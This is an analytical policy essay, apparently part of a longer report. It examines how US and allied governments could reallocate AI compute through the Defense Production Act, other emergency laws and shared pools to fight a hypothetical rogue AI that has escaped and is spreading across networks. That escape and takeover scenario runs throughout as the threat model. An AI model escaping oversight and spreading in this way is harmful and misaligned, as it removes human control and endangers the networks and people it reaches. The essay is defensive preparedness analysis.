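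A plant could have its building and machines and still produce little. In December 1942, General Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, told his staff that four new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. At Willow Run, the workforce grew to 42,506 in June 1943, but output peaked in 1944, with fewer workers. Experience probably explains part of this, although Ford had also moved some of the work to subcontractors. Underused plants like these resemble mobilizable compute that defenders cannot yet apply.

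A carmaker that converted to war production alone would have lost sales to its competitors. The 1942 order solved this problem by stopping all of them at once. AI companies would face the same problem, since one that interrupts its service to help with defense may lose customers to one that does not. Central allocation of compute could solve it too, but whoever allocates the compute also needs to know how much defenders can use. The health department said that many states had at first requested far more ventilators than they needed, and panicked defenders might similarly request too many chips.

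The precedents are least encouraging on speed. GM and Ventec needed a month to deliver their first ventilators, even though the pandemic had already shut down much of the car industry, whereas most large AI clusters would be busy. A rogue AI might act within hours, and the one in the earlier example overtook the defenders in less than four days.

### A data center built for another customer

Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, is a harder test of the claim that compute only needs to be reallocated, because SpaceXAI (then called xAI) had set it up for its own models and used it for its chatbot, Grok. In May 2026, the parent company, SpaceX, agreed to hand over the site's more than 220,000 GPUs "within the month", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX's share-offering filing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus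 2 increasing through May and June at a reduced fee.

Two months, for chips that were already installed, is less than a tenth of the time needed to convert a car engine factory, but it is still far too long for a fast-moving crisis. Neither company in this commercial handover had a reason to treat every hour as urgent, so people might move faster in an emergency. But conditions were otherwise unusually favorable, because the owner was willing, xAI could keep working on Colossus 2, and Anthropic had its own models and engineers and more customer demand than it could serve.

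How long a second handover would take depends on who the defender is. If Anthropic used Colossus 1 for defense, it could send different requests to the models already running there. If a government or another laboratory took over, someone would have to remove Anthropic's work and data, install other software and give new people access, which would be more like the handover of May 2026. If the new user also needed extra security hardware, such as the one-way data links that RAND proposes for the most secure facilities, engineers would have to alter the building, which would be closer to converting a factory.

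Ending the agreements could take longer than the technical work. According to the filing, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end them on 90 days' notice. SpaceX might therefore have to wait three months before it could give the chips to anyone else, unless Anthropic consented or a legal order overrode the agreements.

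## What the Defense Production Act can order a cloud company to do

To override a contract like the one for Colossus 1, the US government would most likely use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The Act lets the President require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. Presidents have used the Act both to expand missile production and to speed up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). There seems to be no public case of an agency using it to take machines away from a cloud company's customers.

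### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. A temporary spending law signed on 2 September moved the deadline from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. When lawmakers returned from their Thanksgiving recess, they had not agreed on what would follow that law. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another temporary extension of government funding as apparently inevitable and reported that the White House thought it could run through 31 March. On 3 December, a betting market put the chance of a shutdown by the 12th at 17.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Another spending law would renew the Act only if Congress included a separate section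 to do so, as it did in September.

The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and for several weeks in October and November 2025. During the earlier lapse, which covered the whole of the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied on older statutes to keep giving military orders priority. Those statutes apply mainly to supplies for the armed forces and would be poorly suited to computing time.

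Four sections of the Act never expire, including one that protects companies from liability for obeying orders under the Act and one that lets competitors cooperate in an emergency. If the rest of the Act lapsed on 11 December, the government could still bring the cloud companies together to plan a defense, but it could not use the Act to order them to take part.

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues introduced. It would extend the Defense Production Act until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

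### A rated order, step by step

If a rogue AI were spreading and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted 100,000 accelerators from a cloud company, DHS would follow a Commerce Department regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700).

A 2012 executive order divided the Defense Production Act's powers among departments by type of resource. It assigned food, energy, health supplies, civil transport and water to other departments and everything else, which would include computing, to Commerce. Commerce lets certain other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, place rated orders for approved programs. Before they do, a cabinet secretary must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure,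 so the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably make this determination if a rogue AI were attacking civilian networks.

The order then needs a rating, either DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both DO and unrated orders. Agencies can use DX only for programs that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense has approved as having the highest national priority. The order must also give a specific delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count. Officials therefore have to know what they want and when they could use it.

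A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. That would be too slow against a fast-growing rogue AI. But an order for emergency preparedness can shorten the limit to as little as 12 hours if officials are preparing for an imminent hazard, or six hours if the hazard has already occurred. The definition of a hazard includes accidental and man-made events, so a rogue AI would probably qualify.

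In the earlier example, getting authority took three of the six days needed to prepare the chips. If it took six hours instead, the chips would be ready after three and a quarter days, and the four days needed to assemble staff would become the bottleneck. However, the six hours start only when the company receives the order. Officials first have to make the written determination, choose a company and draft the order, which could take days if they had not prepared.

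The company must accept the order unless it has a permitted reason to refuse, and it cannot refuse because it has sold all its capacity to unrated customers. If it cannot deliver by the requested date even after displacing unrated work, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted. A defense contractor renting machines under a DO order would therefore keep them if a new DO order arrived, but could lose them to a DX order.

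The government pays for what it orders under the Act. The company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose worse terms. But it can insist on its regular terms of sale and payment, so the Act does not entitle the government to a discount.

Once the company has accepted the order, it must rearrange its schedule as far as necessary to meet the delivery date. If 20,000 of its accelerators are idle, it can use those first and take the other 80,000 from unrated customers. The company largely decides which customers lose their machines, which could be a problem if one of them is an AI laboratory whose models and engineers the defenders need. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order for replacement network equipment would go to the front of the supplier's queue too.

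### Who bears the cost to displaced customers

A displaced customer would have trouble recovering its losses. Under section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because it gave military production priority, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976, a federal appeals court overturned the award and held that the protection could apply even when the government had asked for priority informally.

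The customer could not easily recover the money from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer with a valuable contract for steel sued for compensation after the government took the steel company's entire output for 1918. The Supreme Court decided that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it as property, so the government owed the buyer nothing. OpenAI or Anthropic might be in a similar position if a rated order took the chips they rent.

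These rules make it easier for a cloud company to comply, because it gets the normal price and its customers can't successfully sue it. Those customers have much more reason to object than the company does. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small compared with a cloud company's revenue, so the prospect of prison for executives, or a court order to comply, would probably matter more.

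### Whether computing time counts, and what a company can refuse to sell

The Act's definition of services includes any effort needed for national defense programs and activities. That seems broad enough to cover computing time, although the Act does not mention cloud computing. The government could also cite the definition of facilities, which includes services relating to the use of a building. The regulation leaves some communications services to a separate priority system, so an order for accelerators might not secure the network links that defenders need to reach them.

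It is less clear whether the government can make a company sell something it does not normally offer. Under section 101, the President can require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing an order to accept it. This could include a company that has the right chips but has never rented them out. But under the regulation, unless Commerce directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for a service it does not perform, or for something it produces only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the previous two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold.

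The exception for a company's own use could remove a lot of compute from the ordinary procedure. If Meta has not rented out computing time and Google could protect the half of its compute that it uses internally, the exception could cover roughly 4.5 million H100e across the two companies, more than a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. SpaceXAI weakened any claim to the exception for Colossus 1 when it rented the site to Anthropic.

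The Commerce Department could try to close this gap by directing a company to accept the order anyway. The company might argue that the department had exceeded its own regulation, and the government would reply that the Act itself requires only that the company be capable of filling the order. No court seems to have settled this question for computing.

Even a valid order for machines would not give defenders everything they need. The Act's priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to compel a laboratory's engineers to work. An order to Oracle for capacity at Abilene would free chips but not supply a model to run on them. An order to OpenAI for the use of a model it already sells would provide both the chips and the model, and defenders might not need to install anything. Either order would have a stronger legal basis for sites in the United States than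 for the same companies' sites abroad.

### Priority, allocation and seizure

A rated order gives one buyer priority over other customers. Section 101 also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities across a whole market. Under the regulation, Commerce could order companies to set capacity aside for future rated orders, direct them to take or stop certain actions, or limit how much of a resource may go to a particular use. For example, it might make every large cloud company hold back 2% of its accelerators, or cap the number that may train new models during the crisis.

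Allocation would bind all competitors at once, as the 1942 ban on car production did, but the Commerce Department is supposed to use it only as a last resort, when rated orders cannot meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Allocation has been rare since the Cold War, though the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and other medical supplies from leaving the country.

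To control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, the President must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition for any use of Title I, the part of the Act that contains both powers, but the text of section 101(b) requires it only for controlling general distribution. Under the narrower reading, officials could act faster, because they could place a single rated order with one cloud company without proving that accelerators are scarce.

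Davidson's bill would also let the President use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This restriction might cause little delay during an attack by a rogue AI, since a president can declare a national emergency in an afternoon. It would be a bigger obstacle to preparation, such as ordering companies to set capacity aside while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous.

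The original Defense Production Act allowed the President to requisition equipment, supplies and facilities, but Congress let that power end in 1953. The government can now use the Act to buy time on a company's chips, but the company keeps the chips and its staff continue to run them.

| Power under the Act | What it could do with compute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Put a government order ahead of other customers' | Expires 11 December |
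| Allocation | Make many companies hold back capacity or limit its use | Expires 11 December |
| Collecting information | Find out who has clusters and how large they are | Expires 11 December |
| Financing supply | Help pay for new chips, data centers or power | Expires 11 December |
| Voluntary agreements | Let competitors plan and share capacity | Permanent |
| Requisition | Take chips or buildings | Ended in 1953 |

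In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act to require companies to report any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar rule could give officials a more complete list of sites than outside researchers can compile, but officials would still have to find out what each cluster was doing.

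### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the permitted uses of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude for classified work, but did not allow the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

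Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would invoke the Act or label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products. Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. That Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the supply chain label. Anthropic sued over these measures in March. Because the Pentagon never used the Act, the case did not test whether it could have done so legally.

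Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *Lawfare* that whether the Act could compel Anthropic depended on what the Pentagon demanded. The Pentagon might want the same model without the contractual limits on its use, or it might want Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks. The second demand is harder to justify because it looks like an order for a product that Anthropic does not make. Retraining might also raise a free speech objection if courts treat the choices built into a model as expression. The first demand is also open to dispute, because the regulation lets a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government would answer that a company cannot use those terms to escape its duty to accept the order.

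Defenders against a rogue AI could run into the same dispute. Developers often train their models to refuse hacking tasks, and a team searching for software flaws might want a version without those refusals. If a developer already supplied such a version to trusted customers, an order for more of it would resemble an ordinary rated order. If it had never made one, the government would be asking for a new product, and the developer could object much as Anthropic did. A developer facing a common danger would probably cooperate more than Anthropic did in a dispute about surveillance and weapons, but officials could avoid a dispute by agreeing on defensive versions with developers beforehand.

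### Paying for more supply

The Trump administration has used the Act repeatedly in 2026, mostly to finance production. In April, the President issued several determinations under Title III, which allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In one, he found that natural gas transmission, processing and storage, along with liquefied natural gas capacity, were essential to national defense. On 22 October he made a similar determination for petroleum, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In his memo, he cited constrained financing, long lead times and permitting bottlenecks.

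None of these determinations moves accelerators from one customer to another. More gas could eventually help power more data centers and so increase nominal compute, but pipelines and plants take years to build. Title III could be more useful for preparation. It lets the government install its own equipment in privately owned industrial facilities, so an agency might try to place accelerators for defense in a commercial data center. It also allows purchase commitments, which could persuade a company to build secure capacity that commercial customers would not pay for.

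Money limits how the Act can be used, though perhaps only temporarily. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic law. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. That request is still smaller than OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026.

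### Agreements between competitors

The voluntary agreements that survive a lapse of the Act may be its most useful part for compute. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed among themselves how to divide customers and capacity during a crisis, they might break antitrust law. Section 708 gives companies a defense if they act under a government-approved agreement. It also gives them a defense against breach-of-contract claims when the breach mainly resulted from carrying out the agreement in an emergency. A cloud company that voluntarily interrupted a paying tenant under such an agreement could therefore have some of the protection it would get from a rated order.

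In June 2026, the President authorized the Defense Secretary to form agreements of this kind with munitions manufacturers. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quoted a Pentagon official who wanted companies to "collaborate and solve our problems for us". Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the plan had taken nine months to develop. The pandemic agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after the President declared a national emergency.

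Part of the delay comes from deliberate safeguards. Officials must consult the companies in government-supervised meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose. These safeguards matter because an agreement about compute would bring together companies that already own most of the world's supply. Such an agreement would be of little use if negotiations began only after a rogue AI had escaped. Companies that signed one in advance could settle how much compute each would contribute, whose customers would lose service first and how to share the cost. But joining would be voluntary, and a company that stayed out might gain customers whose service the others had interrupted.

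### Other emergency laws and the steel seizure

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the military conscription law, is the closest thing to a surviving power of seizure. It lets the President order articles or materials for the armed forces and take possession of a plant if its owner refuses to supply them. Congress must have authorized the purchase. The law does not mention services, so it would fit an order for accelerators better than an order for computing time on them. Another statute allows the government to take over manufacturing plants when war is under way or imminent, but a data center does not manufacture anything in the usual sense.

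Under section 706 of the Communications Act, the President can take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, with compensation for their owners. This might help the government disconnect networks, but a court could doubt that a data hall full of accelerators is a communication facility. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows broad controls on transactions involving foreign interests when a threat comes substantially from abroad. A rogue AI that escaped from an American laboratory and ran on American machines might not meet that condition.

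A president might seize data centers first and defend the legality later. President Truman did something similar on 8 April 1952, when he ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act still had its requisition title at the time, but the government's lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" and relied on the President's constitutional powers instead. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

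Justice Jackson's concurring opinion is the usual guide to such cases. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will. Opponents of a data center seizure would point out that Congress let the requisition power end and has renewed the rest of the Act many times without restoring it. The government could reply that Congress never considered an AI system spreading through the country's computers, and that the danger is far more immediate than that of a steel strike.

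In the steel case, a judge refused to block the seizure the day after it began, another ruled against it three weeks later, and the Supreme Court decided the case after 55 days. A fight with a rogue AI might be over by then. So the constitutional limit might not stop a president from taking control for the first few days, although employees who doubted the order was lawful might refuse to carry it out. The government also left the steel mills' managers in place, and it would depend just as heavily on a data center's operators if it seized one.

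### Requisitioning, buying or reserving capacity

Congress could restore the power to requisition property and write it to cover computing. A possible model is the 1950 title, which required the President to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that the government had exhausted other means of getting the property on fair terms. A new version could let officials take the use of a cluster for a fixed period and settle afterwards the just compensation that the Constitution requires. It would reach companies like Meta that might escape a rated order because they rarely sell computing time.

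Opponents of economic intervention object that emergency powers tend to spread. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. A president with the power to seize clusters could threaten a laboratory over an ordinary contract, and the dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Congress could limit the power to short periods and require court approval soon after each seizure. Another objection is that requisition adds little when owners would accept a rated order at the market price, and is least useful when only the owner's staff can run the machines and they are unwilling to do so.

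The government could own some of the capacity instead. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, argues that the government should build and run its own AI infrastructure, because a few private contractors might otherwise control the technology that national security depends on. The Trump administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, but Congress decides whether to appropriate the money.

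If the government owned the chips, it would not need an outside owner's consent to use them in a crisis. But chips bought for defense could be outdated within a few years, and their cost would be hard to defend if they sat idle until a crisis. If agencies used them every day, the government would have to interrupt its own work, and officials would need rules about whose jobs to stop.

Reserving commercial capacity would be cheaper than owning it. An agency could pay a cloud company for the right to take over a set number of accelerators within, for example, six hours. Until the agency used that right, the company could rent them at a discount to customers who accepted the risk of interruption. The agency and the company could agree on the price, security requirements and installation procedure in advance. A reserve of 200,000 H100e would equal all the compute applied in the toy mobilization,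 if defenders could use the whole reserve. With a contract already in place, the government would not need to find a cooperative company or depend on Congress having renewed the Act.

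## Compute in other countries and pooling among allies

The Defense Production Act has no legal authority outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)*, 2021). US officials could not gain use of accelerators in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt just by sending the data center a rated order. They would need help from the owner, the host government, or both.

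### Where the compute is

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves 18% for the rest of the world. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 14.4 million would be in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million elsewhere. The 3.6 million is about twice the size of OpenAI's fleet.

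Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15% in China. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that gives the United States 54% of the world's compute capacity, probably because that estimate isn't limited to AI chips. A study described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* counted 225 cloud regions (groups of large connected data centers) and found AI accelerators in 132 of them, across 33 countries.

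*Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for chips smuggled into China, which may be roughly a third of the country's total. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would put it at around 100,000 H100e.

American companies run much of the compute in other countries. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment, which the researchers used as a rough measure of compute. Among projects reported to involve AI, the US share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of total investment, probably an underestimate, and the researchers could not identify an operator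 for 36%.

If US companies run half of the 3.6 million H100e outside the United States and China, they control about 1.8 million there. If the US government could direct every chip on American soil and none elsewhere, a(t), the share of nominal compute that defenders can direct, would be 0.72. Adding the foreign sites of willing US companies would raise it to about 0.81. The real figure would be lower, because some companies could refuse a rated order even in the United States.

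These shares may change as companies build more data centers. *The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, finds that how quickly a data center gets power affects investors' returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do, so allies that connect data centers quickly may gain the most.

### Four kinds of control over one site

A government can claim authority over anything on its territory and over its own companies when they act abroad. Several governments may therefore claim authority over the same chips, because the land, the owner, the operator and the tenant can each be under a different government.

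Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 accelerators in a data center near Abu Dhabi, and its local subsidiary runs the site. An Emirati firm rents 60,000 of them, and other customers use the remaining 40,000.

| Control over | Who has it | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land | United Arab Emirates (UAE) | The UAE can enter the site or cut its power and network links |
| Chips | American parent company | The US can press the parent to help and restrict its exports of new chips |
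| Daily operation | The parent's Emirati subsidiary | The UAE can instruct the local staff, while the US has to go through the parent |
| Jobs on 60,000 chips | Emirati firm | The UAE can tell the firm to stop its jobs |

If Washington asked for the whole site, the company could free the 40,000 accelerators quickly, subject to its contracts. To free the rest, it would have to persuade the Emirati firm to give them up or break its contract with the firm. An Emirati court would not have to apply the Defense Production Act's protection from liability, so the firm might win a lawsuit there. The UAE could tell the firm to give up its accelerators if it supported the request, or disconnect the site or forbid the local staff to cooperate if it did not.

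The UAE would also struggle to use the site without American help. Its police could occupy the building within hours, but the parent company might hold the passwords and encryption keys in the United States. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government with a legal claim over a data center does not necessarily control it. Control also depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

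Stargate UAE, a real project in Abu Dhabi, divides the roles differently. G42, an Emirati AI company, is paying for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. If that figure is IT power and the hardware resembles Abilene's, the site would start with about 250,000 H100e, more than defenders applied in the entire toy mobilization.

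Washington's influence over such sites comes largely from their need for American chips. A July 2026 Commerce Department rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, receive advanced chips without a license. If they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep this status. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). If G42 came under American ownership, the US government would have a claim over it as a tenant, too.

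License-free access also requires the recipient and every end user to be part of the UAE government or on an approved list, which includes eight US companies. Officials would have to decide whether defenders who borrowed the chips in a crisis counted as end users, and it would be better to settle that beforehand.

Attacks, as well as laws, can make a foreign site unavailable. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). At the end of April, Amazon still expected recovery in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times 2026, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*). The UAE had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus, with Stargate UAE as the first phase, but it will now probably spread the later phases across the country, according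 to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

### What US law can require of a foreign site

The territorial limit on rated orders is less clear for computing time than for steel, because a company in Virginia can deliver computing time from machines in Abu Dhabi. The government might argue that it was ordering from an American company, which could choose where to find the chips. The company could reply that the Act does not cover its foreign operations. The company would probably have the better argument, because US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The company could still choose to fill the order from abroad.

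Foreign sites might be more useful for taking in displaced customers. If a government order took 50,000 accelerators in Virginia, the company could move some of the interrupted work to its machines in Europe, and the government would benefit from foreign capacity without authority over it. This would fail if the European machines were full or the customers had to keep their data in the United States.

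The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, does apply abroad, but only to data. Investigators had obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the warrant did not cover them. Congress responded by requiring American providers to hand over data in their possession, custody or control even when they store it in another country. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order.

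The CLOUD Act requires providers to preserve and disclose information, but nothing in it obliges them to run the government's software or give up machines. Defenders could use it to obtain account and billing records that helped them find copies of the rogue AI on American companies' foreign servers, but they would need another way to get the servers themselves. Taking computing capacity is also more disruptive than taking data, because a provider can copy a customer's files while the customer's jobs keep running but must stop those jobs to give the customer's accelerators to somebody else.

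Sanctions could free up chips in other countries. If the President blocked dealings with a foreign tenant under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an American cloud company would have to stop serving it. But sanctions would not make the company give those chips to defenders, and sanctioning a friendly country's firm would damage the cooperation defenders would need.

### Emergency powers in Europe, Britain and China

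Host governments have authority on their own territory, but legislators have rarely written emergency laws with computing in mind. The European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, has three modes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU law tackling supply chain shocks enters into force*. In contingency mode, the default, the European Commission and the member states hold exercises and watch for early warnings. The Council, which represents the national governments, can switch to vigilance mode for closer monitoring of critical supplies. Emergency mode allows joint purchasing, requests for information from companies and limits on export bans between member states.

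In emergency mode, the Commission can also issue priority-rated requests. These resemble American rated orders, but companies may decline them. A company that accepts must put the request ahead of its other contracts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747* (2024) requires two-tier activation for these measures, which could take too long against a fast-moving rogue AI. Houthoff's *Q&A Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act*, a law firm's guide, describes requests to produce or supply "certain goods", so the Commission might be unable to issue one for computing time, which is a service. Other parts of the Act do cover services.

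Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives the government stronger powers. When an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, ministers can make regulations that let the government requisition property, which could include a data center and its chips, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

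The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill applies more directly to British data centers. As introduced in November 2025, it would regulate most commercial data centers of at least one megawatt and let ministers direct their operators to deal with security threats to the operators' own systems. A minister might use such a direction to make an operator search for hidden copies of the rogue AI, but using one to claim the operator's spare chips would be much harder to justify.

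China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 also lets the authorities requisition civilian equipment, facilities and premises after a decision to mobilize. Companies must comply, and the state must later return the property or pay compensation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally decides on mobilization, but the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act first if the threat is direct and urgent. The law does not mention AI, but its terms are broad enough to cover accelerators. China could therefore mobilize its own data centers against a rogue AI while refusing foreign defenders access.

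### Asking allies for priority

The United States has Security of Supply Arrangements with many of its allies, which let each side ask for priority delivery from companies in the other's country. There were eight in 2021. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, lists 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department that works in much the same way. The UAE, France and Ireland are not on the list.

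None of the arrangements is legally binding. For example, the War Department might buy computing time from a Finnish company and want priority. If the company had signed Finland's voluntary code of conduct, it would have promised to make "every reasonable effort" to help. If it had not, the department would ask the Finnish defense ministry to persuade it to sign or to help anyway, but the company could still refuse.

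Allies can obtain a firmer claim on American companies. The regulation on rated orders, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets foreign buyers use priority ratings to obtain items in the United States for approved programs. If the US government chose to authorize such a rating, an American cloud company would have to treat the ally's order like any other rated order.

The arrangements could probably cover computing. The War Department refers to materials and services, and the International Trade Administration says the agreement with Denmark applies to goods and services that promote national defense. But the US requests are for the War Department's own contracts, so if Homeland Security led the response to a rogue AI, it might have to place its foreign orders through the military. Cloud companies would also have to take part.

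The Congressional Research Service warns that partners may be more likely to ignore non-binding arrangements in an emergency. It suggests that Congress consider penalties, such as suspending an arrangement after a partner fails to comply. A suspension might influence a partner that expected to need American help again, but it would not provide any chips during the crisis.

### Whether allies would hoard capacity

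The evidence for hoarding comes mainly from the pandemic. Hasik (2021), in *The Security of Defense Trade with Allies*, writes that several countries at first restricted exports of medical supplies on which their trading partners depended, and that the United States at times imposed such restrictions and at times was affected by them. He doubts that governments would honor even their supply arrangements in a military crisis. According to an explanatory note in the Conseil d'État's *Texte du projet de règlement grand-ducal* (2026), a draft Luxembourg regulation, unilateral border closures within the EU worsened shortages of masks.

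The US government would make most of the decisions about sharing compute, since the United States has four times as much as all other countries except China combined. It could try to stop cloud companies from serving foreign customers from American data centers, using the same allocation power it used to keep masks in the country in 2020.

Countries have less reason to hoard compute than they had to hoard masks. A mask used in one country can't be used in another, but when one country's defenders fix a flaw in widely used software, every country that installs the update gets the fix. A country also has a direct interest in removing the rogue AI from its neighbors' machines, because copies there can attack it over the internet. Even a selfish government might therefore use some of its chips on common problems.

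Every ally can use fixes to shared software, so governments may be tempted to leave the work of finding flaws to others. Suppose five allies can each free 10 units of compute. Each uses 4 to monitor its own networks and 6 to look for flaws in shared software, for a total of 30 units on the shared search. An ally that held back its 6 units would still benefit from the other 24, and its companies could use the 6 to keep serving customers. If all five did the same, nobody would search. Allies would therefore need a way to check that each had contributed what it promised.

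Monitoring is different because a country that lends out the chips it uses to monitor its own networks becomes less safe. Governments will probably keep enough monitoring capacity at home whatever they have signed. An agreement that allowed for this would be more credible than one that required equal shares of everything.

### What a shared pool would need

Allies would have to agree on when to interrupt commercial work. If all of them had to consent, they would have to wait for the slowest government. If any one of them could start a full mobilization, a false alarm in one country would cost companies in all the others money. As a compromise, any member could start the less disruptive steps, such as sharing records and preparing software, but more members would have to agree before anyone interrupted service to paying customers. The EU's three modes use a similar progression.

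A pool also needs rules about who can use which machines, who pays, who compensates displaced customers and when foreign users must give up the machines. Allies could avoid some of these problems by dividing the work instead of sharing machines. Japanese defenders could check one group of programs on Japanese chips while American defenders checked another, and then they could exchange the repairs. This would require very little access to each other's data centers, but the allies would have to agree on who checks which programs, or they might all search the same code.

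Allies could share repairs more easily than lists of unrepaired flaws. An ally's intelligence service might want to exploit those flaws, and every extra copy of a list would give the rogue AI another chance to steal it.

Running a model on another country's chips requires more trust, because the host might be able to copy the weights or see what the defenders were analyzing. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), raises a similar concern about governments that keep sensitive data abroad, saying that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Estonia has reduced this risk since 2019 by keeping copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data center that local officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. But Luxembourg hosts only stored data, and a government that hosted a foreign defensive agent would also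 have to worry about what the agent might do on its networks.

Allies could lower that risk by testing one another's models before a crisis and giving foreign models only isolated work, such as reading code. Each country could instead run models it already trusts. Smaller countries may not have a capable model of their own, though, and might have to choose between an American model and a weaker one.

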